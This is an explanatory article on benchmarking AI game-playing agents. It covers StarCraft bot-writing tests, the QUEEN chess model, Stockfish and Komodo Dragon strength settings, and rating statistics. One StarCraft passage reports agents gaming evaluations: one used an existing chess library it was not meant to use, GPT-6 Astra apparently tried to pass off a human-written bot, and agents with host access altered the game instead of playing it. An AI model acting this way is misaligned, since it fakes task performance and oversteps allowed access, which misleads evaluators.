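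*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, September 2026) applies the same idea to the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. Each model has one hour to write a program, or bot, in C++. It can compile the bot, play practice games and read reports on them. Ten models each wrote five bots, which played one another as well as nine strong bots by human programmers and three simple demonstration bots. The score is based on a bot's expected win rate against the human-written and demonstration bots, scaled so that the weakest demonstration bot scores 0 and the best human-written bot, Stardust, scores 100.

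GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place in the earlier version of the benchmark. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports that Astra led alone in the October version, but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three best human-written bots. All models shared one harness in the earlier version, while in October each used its own company's harness, so the new ranking doesn't show that Astra improved relative to Opus.

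The strongest predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong bots. Models with higher scores also tended to do better on four public programming benchmarks. Both findings suggest that the task tests programming and experimentation more than play. In *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow), models control the game directly. None got beyond beginner level, although Codex with the Astra model won all 18 of its games at very high reasoning effort. Some models took so long to decide what to do that they lost the game in the meantime. A bot avoids this delay because its author works out the strategy before the game.

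Progress has been quick, though the games and tests differ. In *CodeClash* (2025), an earlier benchmark in which models' programs compete, the best model won no rounds against an expert's bot.

When a program does the playing, testers have to check who wrote it. One of Acher and Jézéquel's agents was supposed to build an engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, but its early drafts used an existing Python chess library. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage by taking a human-written bot. Agents with access to the host computer have also sometimes altered the game instead of playing it, so testers must block that access.

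### An engine inside the model

An agent can also contain an engine's knowledge without calling an outside program. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a model with about four billion parameters that chooses a move, predicts how play will continue, and explains its choice. They estimate its rating at 2697, well above those of the general-purpose models they tested.

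QUEEN connects SmolLM3, a small general language model, to an existing network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network plays at a nearly superhuman level even without search. It represents the board as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and refines them over 15 layers. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the two networks with 16 cross-attention blocks. Each block uses the language model's current state to determine which squares matter for the next word, then adds information about those squares from Leela's network. Earlier layers of Leela feed earlier layers of the language model. The strength of each connection starts at zero and increases gradually during training, so that it doesn't disrupt the language model at the beginning.

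#### How QUEEN learned to play

The first stage trained the bridge to read Leela's network and left both original networks unchanged. The model answered questions about where the pieces stood, then about possible moves and attacks, and then about the same things after a sequence of up to eight moves. It answered 96% of new questions of the hardest type correctly.

Next, the model learned the format of an explanation from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this point it had a rating of 1782. Seven rounds of distillation followed, in which the model learned to produce directly what it had previously needed several steps to work out. One round goes like this:

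1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst.
2. The model explains the three positions that follow. If it makes a mistake in one of them, the process starts again from there, because the position is still too hard to learn from.
3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three explanations into one for the original position, with instructions to add nothing new.
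4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the model's original one, and the explanation is kept only if the line is no worse.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

The ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. Each rating is based on few games, so the drop in the fifth round may be due to chance, but the overall gain of 915 points is too large to be due to chance.

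#### Whose strength is it?

Bhaskar and colleagues see QUEEN as a way to put an expert's knowledge into words. They checked whether it copies Leela's choice and then invents a reason. In 53.8% of 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela. This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because someone picking at random from five equally good moves would disagree with Leela 80% of the time. Choosing a different move in such positions also makes almost no difference to the quality of play.

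The other reading is that most of the rating comes from the encoder, Leela's network. The encoder alone is stronger than QUEEN, so the language model adds explanations but loses some strength. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the encoder with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating fell to 514. They ran this test before the seven rounds, so 514 should be compared with 1782 rather than 2697, which would overstate the effect. Another model that lost all 32 of its games also received 514, so that figure is probably just the bottom of the scale. On tactical puzzles, the share of first moves that were not mistakes fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

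However, a language model has to learn to read the encoder before it can use it. With Leela's network in place but without the question training, the rating was also 514, and the puzzle result was only 1.3%. The seven rounds then improved the rating a great deal with the same encoder, though Stockfish corrected moves and filtered examples throughout. No one has tried the seven rounds without the encoder, which would show how much a language model could learn from them alone.

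On the whole, the evidence favours the second reading of the rating, since 2697 greatly overstates how well the language model itself plays chess. QUEEN's explanations are a separate and less complete achievement. GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well explanations used chess concepts, and gave QUEEN's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. A model may favour its own writing, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored higher than QUEEN, at 3.30.

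In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of what a connection to an engine's internal state adds. They trained two versions of a language model that both received the chess engine Leela's best moves and evaluations as text, but only one also received its internal state. That version did better on all six tasks, which included imitating human players and commenting on games, while the other tended just to follow the engine. The tasks did not measure playing strength, but the design shows how to separate the effect of the connection from that of the engine's advice.

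### Which comparisons assign the credit?

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures what changes. Each kind of agent needs a different one:

| Agent | Comparison needed | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Code as harness | The same model with a list of legal moves, with forfeits counted separately | Whether the code improves play or only prevents illegal moves |
| Search guided by a model | The model without search, and the search without the model | How much each contributes |
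| Code as world model | The same search with the game's true rules | Whether mistakes in the model's code cost any games |
| Program written by a model | The starting code and example programs unchanged, and the same task with other models | What the model added as a programmer |
| Engine inside a model | The engine's network alone, and the language model with the same training but no engine | Whether the strength comes from the engine or the language model |

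Removing only one part can give misleading results, because two parts that are weak separately may be strong together, as the model and the search were in Connect Four. A fair test would also let the model without search use a similar amount of computation, since a search with 2,000 simulations may call its model about 2,000 times for one move.

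## How are chess engines set to a chosen strength?

An error in an anchor opponent's rating causes an error in the game agent's rating. Besides limited-strength engines and the random player, testers use engines given little time to search and models that imitate human players. Most of these opponents come with a rating, but the evidence for those ratings varies a great deal.

### Stockfish's two strength options

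Stockfish's Skill Level option runs from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength. Its UCI_Elo option takes a rating between 1320 and 3190, which the engine converts into a skill level. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, UCI_Elo takes precedence if a tester sets both, but it works only when UCI_LimitStrength is on. That option is off by default, so a tester who sets UCI_Elo to 1500 but forgets to turn on UCI_LimitStrength gets a full-strength opponent.

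Both options weaken the engine by the same rule, which is in the source code of Stockfish. The engine normally looks for one best move. With a strength limit, it scores at least four candidate moves (or all of them, if fewer are legal), adds a bonus to each score, and plays the move with the highest total:

```
w     = 120 − 2 × level
bonus = (w × gap + spread × r) / 128
```

Here, gap is how far the move scores below the best one, and spread is the difference between the best and worst candidates' scores, capped at one pawn. r is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1, drawn separately for each move.

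The first part of the bonus cancels most of a bad move's disadvantage. At level 0, w is 120, so a move that is one pawn worse than the best ends up only a sixteenth of a pawn behind. The random part can then add up to 0.93 pawns. Suppose the four candidates are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 pawn worse than the best move. The rule gives them these chances:

| Loss compared with the best move | Chance at level 0 | Chance at level 19 |
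|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 50% |
| 0.2 pawns | 27% | 32% |
| 0.5 pawns | 24% | 15% |
| 1 pawn | 20% | 2% |

Level 0 therefore chooses almost at random among the four moves it ranks highest. It makes a huge blunder only when the position has fewer than four decent moves.

The level also determines when the engine chooses. A copy of the code in a 2026 engine derived from Stockfish makes the choice at a depth of one plus the level, rounded down, and contains the formula that turns UCI_Elo into a level. It gives these values:

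| UCI_Elo | Skill level | Depth at which the engine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1320 | 0 | 1 |
| 1500 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2000 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 2500 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 3190 | 18.4 | 19 |

At the lower settings, a faster computer or a longer time limit should make almost no difference to the engine's strength, because the engine chooses its move within a few milliseconds and the rest of the search doesn't affect that choice. At the 3190 setting, a short time limit could stop the search before depth 19 and weaken the engine further.

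#### What the UCI_Elo number rests on

Stockfish's developers played the engine at various skill levels against versions of another engine, Stash, and fitted the formula to the results. Each player had two minutes plus one second per move. The developers took the scale from a list by CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess engines. The list is named CCRL 40/4 in the documentation and CCRL Blitz in the code. The Blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed in May is based on almost two million games by 2,782 programs, played at a time control equivalent to two minutes plus one second per move on a desktop processor from 2013.

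No humans play in that pool, so a UCI_Elo of 1500 is not a human rating of 1500. Pohl (2026), who runs a separate engine rating list, calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine chess has no realistic human ratings.

The calibration has also changed. Until 2019, skill levels went up in whole steps. VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207*, made fractional levels possible and noted that the step from 10 to 11 was worth about 143 points in fast games. Two weeks later, VandeVondele (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, added UCI_Elo and checked it in a tournament, where settings of 1375, 2289 and 2837 produced ratings of 1407, 2290 and 2792, with error margins of roughly 25 to 50 points. He described the link to CCRL as "a bit weak". The whole scale depended on one engine, Goldfish, and a second engine was 200 points above it in the tournament but 300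 above it on CCRL's list. The developers recalibrated the option for Stockfish 16, released in 2023, so the same UCI_Elo may not mean the same strength in versions 15 and 16.

Other engines offer an option with the same name, but calibrated to different ratings. In a forum thread called *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, a programmer describes calibrating SlowChess to another rating list, SSDF, and weakening it only by limiting how many positions it searches per second.

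#### Why the scale stops at 1320

The minimum is the rating that Skill Level 0 achieves. According to a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, a discussion from before the recalibration, there is no deeper reason for it. A player rated 600 points lower would score about 3% against the engine at this setting, or roughly one point in thirty games, which would give very little information about the player's strength.

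Lichess's computer opponents run on Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for chess variants, which accepts skill levels down to −20. *Stockfish level and its rating*, a Lichess user's blog post, lists the settings for Lichess level 1 as skill −9, depth 5 and 50 milliseconds per move, and its rating as 800. Other users have put the same level at 250 or "under 400" on other scales, mostly without saying how they know. Readers of a benchmark that names "Lichess level 1" as the opponent can therefore identify its settings fairly well but learn little about its rating.

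### Limits on depth, nodes and time

A tester can also restrict the engine's search instead of changing how it chooses moves. UCI allows limits on depth in plies, on nodes (the number of positions searched) and on time per move. If a tester sets several limits, the search stops at whichever it reaches first. None of these limits comes with a rating, so the tester has to measure the restricted engine's rating by playing it against opponents of known strength.

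A depth limit doesn't depend on the computer's speed, but the number of positions searched to reach it can vary. In two sample searches of the starting position in Stockfish's documentation, the engine searched 174 and 609 positions to reach depth 5. A low depth limit also doesn't make the engine play like a beginner, because even at depth 1 it follows captures beyond the nominal limit and evaluates the result with its neural network.

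A node limit is easier to reproduce than a time limit. With one thread (one strand of computation), the same version and the same settings, an engine should make the same move on a slow laptop as on a server. The limit is approximate. In one documented example, a search limited to 1,000 nodes stopped after 1,003.

The number of positions an engine can search within a time limit depends on the hardware. Stockfish's sample searches run at roughly 300,000 positions per second, or about 30,000 in a tenth of a second. A computer half as fast would search about 15,000 in that time. Speed can vary even on one machine, because many recent processors combine fast and slow cores, and Stockfish's developers warn that the operating system sometimes puts the engine on the slow ones. A harness that runs dozens of games at once may also slow the engine.

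An engine's strength at a given time limit also depends on its version. Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at about the same quality, so it is a considerably stronger opponent at 0.1 seconds per move.

For games with a clock, Stockfish offers a compromise called nodestime, which converts time into positions. With nodestime at 600, a game of 300 seconds plus 3 seconds per move gives the engine

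```
(300,000 + 3,000) milliseconds × 600 = 181.8 million positions
```

for the whole game, however long they actually take.

### Komodo Dragon's levels

Komodo Dragon is a chess engine whose levels reach much lower than Stockfish's. The first version has levels 1 to 25, with 25 as full strength. Kolasani and colleagues chose it for LLM Chess and used levels 1 to 10 as anchor opponents. Komodo Chess' *README.txt*, the developers' own instructions for the engine, gives the rule for converting a level into a rating:

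```
rating = (level + 1) × 125
```

Level 1 is therefore 250, level 5 is 750 and level 10 is 1375. The developers, Larry Kaufman and Mark Lefler, call this "a good estimate based on chess.com games", but they don't say how many games they used or give a margin of error. They intend level 1 to be an even match for an almost complete beginner in quick games of about ten minutes per player. They expect the equivalent ratings to be a few hundred points lower if the human plays as carefully as in a serious tournament.

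Below level 25, Dragon searches less deeply and uses a distorted evaluation. It moves almost instantly, and its strength shouldn't depend on the computer's speed, but it does depend on the number of threads. The levels assume one thread. Using two adds about 20 points, four about 40 and sixteen about 80. Kaufman explains in *Komodo Dragon 2.6 Released*, a forum thread about a later version, that the weakening comes mostly from reduced depth above a rating of about 1500 and mostly from randomness below it.

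Some evidence casts doubt on the labels. Kaufman's *What level is a 300 rating?* describes a student with a Chess.com rating of 320, based on hundreds of games, who beat Dragon at every setting up to 1000 and lost only at 1100. This is one student, and the engine was probably a later version with different levels, but a gap of almost 700 points is hard to dismiss. At the other end of the scale, jamesthetall complains in *Komodo skill levels and Elo rating* that Chess.com's ratings for its Komodo opponents are hundreds of points too high around level 20, and cites an opening move that no decent player would make. Those opponents run in the user's browser and may differ from the downloadable engine.

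Both stories suggest that the engine plays worse than its label. If that is true of the levels in LLM Chess, the benchmark overstates how strong its models are relative to people on Chess.com. The ranking of the models would be more reliable, since they all faced the same engine, though not all at the same levels.

The strength a level number represents also depends on the engine version. Pohl (2021), in *KomodoDragon 2.5 is out*, reports that Dragon 2.5 has 35 levels, each worth 100 points on FIDE's human scale. Level 10 is thus 1000 on that scale in version 2.5, but 1375 on a different scale in the first version. The later engine may be hard to obtain for repeat tests, because Komodo Chess' *Dragon 2.5* (2021) is no longer on sale as of May 31, 2026.

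### Opponents that imitate people

Developers can train a model to play like a person of a given strength instead of making a strong engine play badly. The best-known example is Maia, which researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft introduced in 2020. They sorted Lichess games by the players' ratings and trained a separate neural network on each group, from 1100 to 1900. Each network learns to predict the move the human made in each position. This training rewards a bad move if the human played it, unlike ordinary engine training, which rewards good moves. Maia then plays the move with the highest predicted probability, without any search.

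Maia-1100 was trained on games by players rated about 1100, yet its own rating on Lichess is about 1600. Both ratings are on the Lichess scale, so a difference between scales can't explain the gap. Most of the gap probably arises because Maia always plays the move it predicts is most likely. Suppose 60% of 1100-rated players recapture a piece in some position, and the other 40% make ten different mistakes, 4% each. Even if Maia predicts these percentages correctly, it recaptures every time. Its moves are like a majority vote of weak players, so it rarely makes the mistakes that only a few of them make.

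One remedy is to draw moves at random in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so that Maia would go wrong in 40% of such positions. But this depends on accurate predictions for rare moves. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, gives the example of a model that puts 95% on the right move and 5% on strange blunders. It would make about two blunders in a 40-move game and lose to any competent player.

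Marcus compared three newer models of this kind in October 2026: Maia-3, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1. They predicted human moves in Lichess games from September 2026, which none of them had seen in training. These are two of the grades, out of 100:

| Model | Parameters | Predicting human moves | Matching strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 96 | 81 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 85 | 56 |
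| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 99 | 48 |

The model with the best predictions was the worst at matching a chosen strength. Maia-3 played too well at low ratings, and Allie's strength drifted from the target at both ends of the rating scale. Marcus concludes that only Chessbook-1 plays at the right strength at every rating.

Marcus also developed Chessbook-1, chose the measures and set the grading scale, so this ranking needs an independent check. The grades aren't rating points, so a tester can't use a 56 to work out how far to correct Maia-3's label. The finding that good prediction doesn't guarantee the right strength is more convincing, because Maia-1100 had shown the same thing years earlier. It also means that Chessbook-1's own high prediction grade doesn't show that it plays at the right strength, so the finding doesn't simply favor Marcus's model. Until someone else repeats the comparison,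 a tester who uses any of these models as an anchor opponent should measure its rating rather than trust the label.

### The random player as a floor

The random player is the easiest opponent to reproduce because it has no version, settings or hardware requirements. Kolasani and colleagues estimated its rating on the Dragon scale at −122.3 by playing 1,000 games against each of four Dragon levels. With so many games, chance should contribute little error, but any error in Dragon's labels also affects the estimate, so reporting it to one decimal place overstates its accuracy. If all four levels were really 100 points weaker than their labels, the random player's rating would be about −222.

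The random player's rating of −122.3 is 372 points below level 1, so the Elo formula predicts that it will score about 10% against that level. It seldom gives checkmate, so much of that score presumably comes from draws. That makes its rating sensitive to the rules for ending a game. If a harness declares a draw after a fixed number of moves, the random player gets half a point whenever its opponent fails to checkmate it within that limit.

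The rating of a program that plays random moves is worth measuring because guesses can be far off. In the discussion of Stockfish's minimum setting, one commenter puts it at 1200. That seems far too high, since the program would then score about three points in ten games against Stockfish at its old minimum of 1350.

### Why a weakened engine makes different mistakes

People tend to make mistakes when a position is hard, for example when the refutation of a natural move is four plies away. Stockfish's random bonus doesn't depend on what a person would find hard. Suppose White has just captured Black's queen, Black can recapture, and the three other candidate moves score nine pawns worse. Almost any human beginner who knows how the pieces move will recapture. By the rule above, Stockfish fails to recapture about 18% of the time at level 0 and always recaptures from level 3 upwards.

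Level 0 is still better than a beginner at some things. Checkmate scores so far above every other move that no random bonus can close the gap, so the engine never misses a mate in one. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) tested Stockfish 18 at level 0 on 300 puzzles with a forced mate in one, two or three moves, and it solved 64% of them completely.

Overall, a limited Stockfish does not play much like a person. In Marcus's figures, with its rating set to match the human player's, it chose the human's move only 24% to 40% of the time, compared with about 57% for the three human-like models on blitz games.

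These differences could raise or lower a language model's rating. A model that plays cautiously and takes free pieces will do well against an engine that occasionally gives one away in a quiet position, which a person of the same rating might not do. A model that tracks the board poorly and leaves its own pieces undefended will do badly, because even a shallow search finds most simple captures, while a human beginner often overlooks them. Dragon's games may also soon leave the well-known openings that a language model can play from memory, because Dragon uses no opening book (a stored list of standard moves) at levels 1 and 2 and only one move from it at level 3. A direct test would play the same language models against a limited engine and a human-like model with equal measured ratings, and compare the results.

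### What a test has to report

Readers can't interpret "Stockfish at 1500" without knowing how the tester produced it. A usable description of the opponent includes at least the following:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Engine and exact version | Developers recalibrate options, renumber levels and fix errors |
| Option and value | Skill Level 5 and UCI_Elo 2000 are different settings, and UCI_LimitStrength must be on for the second |
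| Limit on time, nodes or depth | A limit may weaken the engine beyond its label |
| Hardware, threads and number of parallel games | Together they determine how much an engine can search in a given time |
| Opening positions or book | They affect how varied the games are and how large the rating differences come out |
| Source of the rating | An engine list, a developer's estimate and the tester's own games are different kinds of evidence |

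Until July 2026, Stockfish could crash or return an illegal move when a tester combined limited strength with endgame tablebases, which store perfect play for positions with few pieces. Macůrek (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817*, traced the fault to the rule for choosing a weaker move. A harness that counts an opponent's crash as a win would have awarded the agent points for such a crash.

Testers can easily forget to vary the opening positions, because every chess game can begin from the same one. Tang played 1,050 games between full-strength Stockfish and its weaker levels without an opening book, and about 9% of the positions overlapped between games despite the random element in the weaker levels. Two engines without a random element may repeat an entire game, and the copies add no information. Engine testers avoid this problem by starting from a large set of prepared openings, as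 VandeVondele did for the first UCI_Elo calibration. Unusual starting positions also make it harder for language models to play the first moves from memory.

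## How do game results become a rating?

An agent's rating is the number that best fits its results against its opponents. The methods below all use the expected-score formula from the first section. They differ in whether they process the games all at once or one at a time, and in what they assume about the opponents.

### Fitting one rating to fixed opponents

Human ratings change after each game or tournament. For LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues keep the rating of every Dragon level fixed and look for the single rating R that makes all of a model's results together most probable. Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate. Let S_i be the model's score in game i (1, ½ or 0) and E_i(R) the score that the formula predicts for a player rated R. The quantity to maximise is

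```
ln L(R) = Σ [ S_i · ln E_i(R) + (1 − S_i) · ln(1 − E_i(R)) ]
```

where a draw counts as half a win and half a loss. The slope of this curve is (ln 10 / 400) · Σ (S_i − E_i(R)). At the peak the slope is zero, so

```
Σ (S_i − E_i(R)) = 0
```

The best rating is therefore the one at which the expected total score equals the actual total. The expected total always rises with R, so there is never more than one solution, and a computer can find it by trial and error. With a single opponent, ordinary algebra is enough:

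```
R = R_opp + 400 · log10( s / (1 − s) )
```

Here s is the share of points the model scored. A model that scores 75% against an opponent rated 750 gets a rating of 750 + 400 · log10(3), or about 941.

Once the opponents and the number of games against each are fixed, only the total score affects the rating. A model that beats the strong opponents and loses to the weak ones gets the same rating as a model that does the opposite, provided they score the same number of points.

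### How many games a rating needs

The more sharply the likelihood curve bends at its peak, the more precise the estimate. The Fisher information measures this sharpness, and the standard error follows from it:

```
I(R) = (ln 10 / 400)² · Σ E_i · (1 − E_i)
standard error = 1 / √I(R)
95% interval   = R ± 1.96 standard errors
```

In an even game, E · (1 − E) is 0.25, so N such games give a standard error of about 347/√N rating points. Thirty games, a common number in LLM Chess, give a standard error of 63 points, or a 95% margin of ±124. A margin of ±50 requires 186 games, and ±25 requires 742. If two models have played 30 games each, their ratings must differ by about 176 points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

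The formula gives a margin of error that is a little too wide when many games are drawn, because draws make results vary less. If half of 30 even games are draws, the true margin is about ±88. Repeated games make the formula's margin too narrow, because it counts each copy as new evidence.

Games between players of very different strength carry much less information:

| Rating gap | Expected score, stronger player | Information per game, compared with an even game | Margin from 30 games | Games needed for ±50 |
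|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | ±124 | 186 |
| 200 | 76% | 73% | ±146 | 255 |
| 400 | 91% | 33% | ±216 | 562 |
| 800 | 99% | 4% | ±628 | 4,731 |

OpenAI's o3-mini at low reasoning effort, for example, scored 3.5 points in 33 games against Dragon's lowest level. Before any correction for colour, this result gives it a rating of about −120, roughly equal to the random player's, with a margin of error of more than 190 points either way.

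If a model wins every game, its rating has no finite estimate, because the equation requires an expected score of exactly 1 and the formula stays below 1 for every finite rating. Raising R always makes the record more probable, so the curve has no peak. Similarly, if the model loses every game, the estimate goes to minus infinity. LLM Chess searches only ratings from 400 points below the weakest opponent to 400 above the strongest, so with a single opponent it finds no solution for any score above about 91%.

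If a model wins every game, a tester can still report a lower bound on its rating. A player that wins 90.5% of its games against an opponent will win 30 in a row about one time in twenty. Thirty straight wins are therefore good evidence that a model is at least 390 points stronger than its opponent, but the tester can't tell from them whether the gap is 500 points or 2,000. To find out, the tester can match the model against stronger opponents until it starts to lose.

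### Does one number describe o3?

The method assumes that a single rating predicts a model's results against every opponent. LLM Chess allows a test of this assumption, because OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, played six Dragon levels at low reasoning effort. It scored 122.5 points in 197 games. The equation gives a rating of 723 with a margin of ±65, and Kolasani and colleagues add 35 points because the model always played Black, which makes 758. The table leaves out that correction:

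| Dragon level | Labelled rating | o3's score | Score predicted for a 723 player | Rating implied by this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 82% | 94% | 511 |
| 2 | 375 | 73% | 88% | 545 |
| 3 | 500 | 76% | 78% | 698 |
| 4 | 625 | 68% | 64% | 757 |
| 5 | 750 | 72% | 46% | 913 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3% | 2% | 773 |

The results against levels 5 and 10 each imply a rating above 723, but those against levels 1 and 2 lower the estimate. Against levels 1 and 2, o3 scored nine points fewer than a 723 player should, and against level 5 it scored eight more. These differences nearly cancel in the total, which is all the equation uses. The 33 games against level 10 have little effect on the rating because they were so lopsided that they supply less than 3% of the information.

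A misfit this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The margin of ±65 doesn't reflect the misfit because it is calculated as if the one-number model were correct. Games against only levels 1 to 4 would have given a rating of about 650, and games against only levels 5 and 10 would have given about 890.

When results against different opponents disagree, the rating also depends on how they are combined. Acher and Jézéquel calculate a separate rating from each opponent and average these ratings, giving more weight to those with smaller standard errors. For o3 this gives about 697, 26 points below the maximum-likelihood figure. Their method also gives no weight to a perfect score against an opponent, because its standard error is infinite, while the single equation still uses that result.

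#### Could forfeits be the cause?

Forfeits would produce this pattern. A model that forfeits a fifth of its games can't score more than 80%, even against the weakest opponent. If o3 forfeited that often and otherwise played at a rating of about 930, it would score 78%, 77%, 74%, 68%, 59% and 6% against the six levels, which is much closer to the actual results than the prediction from a single number.

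But there is little sign of such forfeits. None of o3's games against Dragon at this setting ended in a timeout. Against the random player, it played 41 games without a forfeit. If it forfeited a fifth of its games, the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000. Kolasani and colleagues do not break down its losses to Dragon by cause, so it may have made more illegal moves against the engine, though there is no obvious reason why it would. Their list of timeouts also counts three more games at level 5 than their results do. Even if o3 lost all three, its score there would be 66%, still far above the predicted 46%.

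Grok 3 Mini at high effort, a reasoning model from xAI, had the same problem. Its fitted rating of 421 predicts 73% against level 1 and 13% against level 5, but it scored 52% and 25%. It had no forfeits in 44 games against the random player either. Since the scores of two models from different companies varied less between levels than their ratings predict, the more likely cause is that Dragon's levels are closer in strength than their labels indicate. The labeled gap between levels 1 and 5 is 500 points, but Grok's results imply a gap of about 200 and o3's about 100.

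Blunders serious enough to lose against any opponent could also flatten the scores, as forfeits would. Games between the levels would help to show whether the labels are right. If they are, level 2 should score about 67% against level 1. Kolasani and colleagues played 1,000 games between these two levels to check that the engine varies its play, but they don't give the score.

Flattened scores have also been a problem in human ratings. Sonas (2024) found in *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024* that players with a 200-point advantage scored 68% in five years of rated games, not the predicted 76%. The formula predicts 68% for a gap of only 131 points. According to FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), the federation compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024 to bring results back into line with its tables.

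Forfeits affect some other ratings in LLM Chess. Fourteen of the 63 games that OpenAI's o4-mini played against Dragon at high effort ended in a timeout. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted timeouts against Dragon as losses, but the totals in their results match the 49 games that didn't time out. Excluding the timeouts gives the model a rating of about 408 with the colour correction, while counting them as losses gives about 316.

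### The correction for always playing Black

White moves first and has a small advantage, so a model that always plays Black scores slightly less than it would with both colours. To correct for this, Kolasani and colleagues add 35 points to every rating. They cite Sonas (2002), in *The Sonas Rating Formula*, for the finding that White scores about 54% against an equally rated opponent, and they equate this with 35 points. Under the logistic formula, however, 54% corresponds to

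```
400 · log10(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 28 points
```

and a 35-point advantage gives 55%.

Two estimates of White's advantage in rating points can differ and both be right if they come from different sets of games. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* covers about 2.1 million tournament games among players rated 2000 or more. White scored 0.0407 points per game more than the ratings predicted, and adding 35 points to White's rating removed the surplus. If all the games had been between equally rated players, 28 points would have been enough. Many were not, and an extra rating point changes the expected score less when the players are unevenly matched, so more points are needed to produce the same surplus. A typical gap of 160 points between opponents would give an average of about 35.

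The seven-point difference is small compared with the margin of ±65, and the correction doesn't affect the ranking because it is the same for every model. However, White's advantage was measured among strong human players and may not apply to language models. Two models also played as White against the random player. Grok 3 Mini's score at low effort rose from 62% as Black to 78% as White, and o4-mini's rose from 73% to 83%. These changes correspond to 140 and 104 rating points, while the correction implies 70 (35 with each colour). With 30 games per colour, each estimate has a margin of around ±200, which is too wide to test the correction well. A benchmark can avoid this problem by having each model play both colours equally often.

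### Updating the rating after every game

The Elo system for human players works differently. After each game it moves the old rating towards the latest result:

```
new rating = old rating + K · (S − E)
```

With K = 32, a win against an equal opponent adds 16 points. A win against an opponent rated 400 points higher adds 29, while a loss to the same opponent subtracts 3. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each update uses one game to take a small step up the same likelihood curve, and K sets the size of the step. A large K lets the rating follow an improving player but makes the rating noisier.

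*OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to rate agents that have to learn how poorly documented tools behave. In the chess part, the agent chooses which of several engines will move, rather than choosing the moves itself. Each agent starts with a rating of 1200 and plays 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, with K = 32.

An Elo rating that is updated after each game depends on the order of the games. Take an agent that starts at 1200 and wins ten games and loses ten against opponents rated 1200. It finishes at about 1152 if the wins come first and about 1248 if the losses come first. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 1200 in both cases.

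Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for people, because they improve and decline. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual evaluation, notes that a language model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further, so the order of its games should not matter. Giving recent games more weight then only adds noise. In even games without draws, a rating with K = 32 fluctuates by roughly 100 points in each direction, however many games the model plays. A maximum-likelihood estimate from 300 such games would have a margin of ±39 points.

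Hallinan and colleagues replay the 300 results in 1,000 random orders and report the average final rating, which removes most of the effect of order. *HumorRank* (2026), a tournament that ranks models by how funny they are, does the same with ten orders.

Hallinan and colleagues call their procedure bootstrapping, but it shuffles the same 300 results each time instead of resampling them. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it, a bootstrap draws a new list of games from the old one with replacement, so that some games appear twice and others not at all, and then recalculates the ratings. The spread over many such lists shows how far the rating might move if the agent played a fresh set of games. Shuffling can't show this, and the published chess ratings have no margin of error.

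### Glicko and the rating deviation

The Glicko system gives each player a rating and a rating deviation, or RD, which works like a standard error. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, use it on a platform where language models play one another. Every player starts at 1500 with an RD of 350. After each game, the system combines the old uncertainty with the information from the new result:

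```
1 / (new RD)² = 1 / (old RD)² + (ln 10 / 400)² · g² · E · (1 − E)
```

The last term is the Fisher information from one game, multiplied by g². The factor g is below 1 and shrinks as the opponent's RD grows, because a result against a player of unknown strength gives less information. A player's own RD also controls how far their rating moves. If a newcomer with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350 beats an established player with the same rating and an RD of 50, the newcomer's rating rises by 175 points and its RD falls to 248. The established player loses about 5 points.

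Liu and colleagues use the same mathematics to choose opponents. Since E · (1 − E) is largest when two players are equally strong, their program prioritizes opponents with similar ratings and low RDs. They report that a new player reaches an RD below 100 within about 30 games, which still allows a margin of nearly ±200 points.

Starting from a finite rating and RD also prevents a perfect record from producing an infinite rating, but it makes the result depend on the starting value of 1500. None of the language models could beat Maia-1100, the network that imitates human players, and its Glicko rating was 2220 after 44 games. If it had no draws either, its results set no upper limit on its strength, and the 2220 reflects the starting value and the number of games as well as its play.

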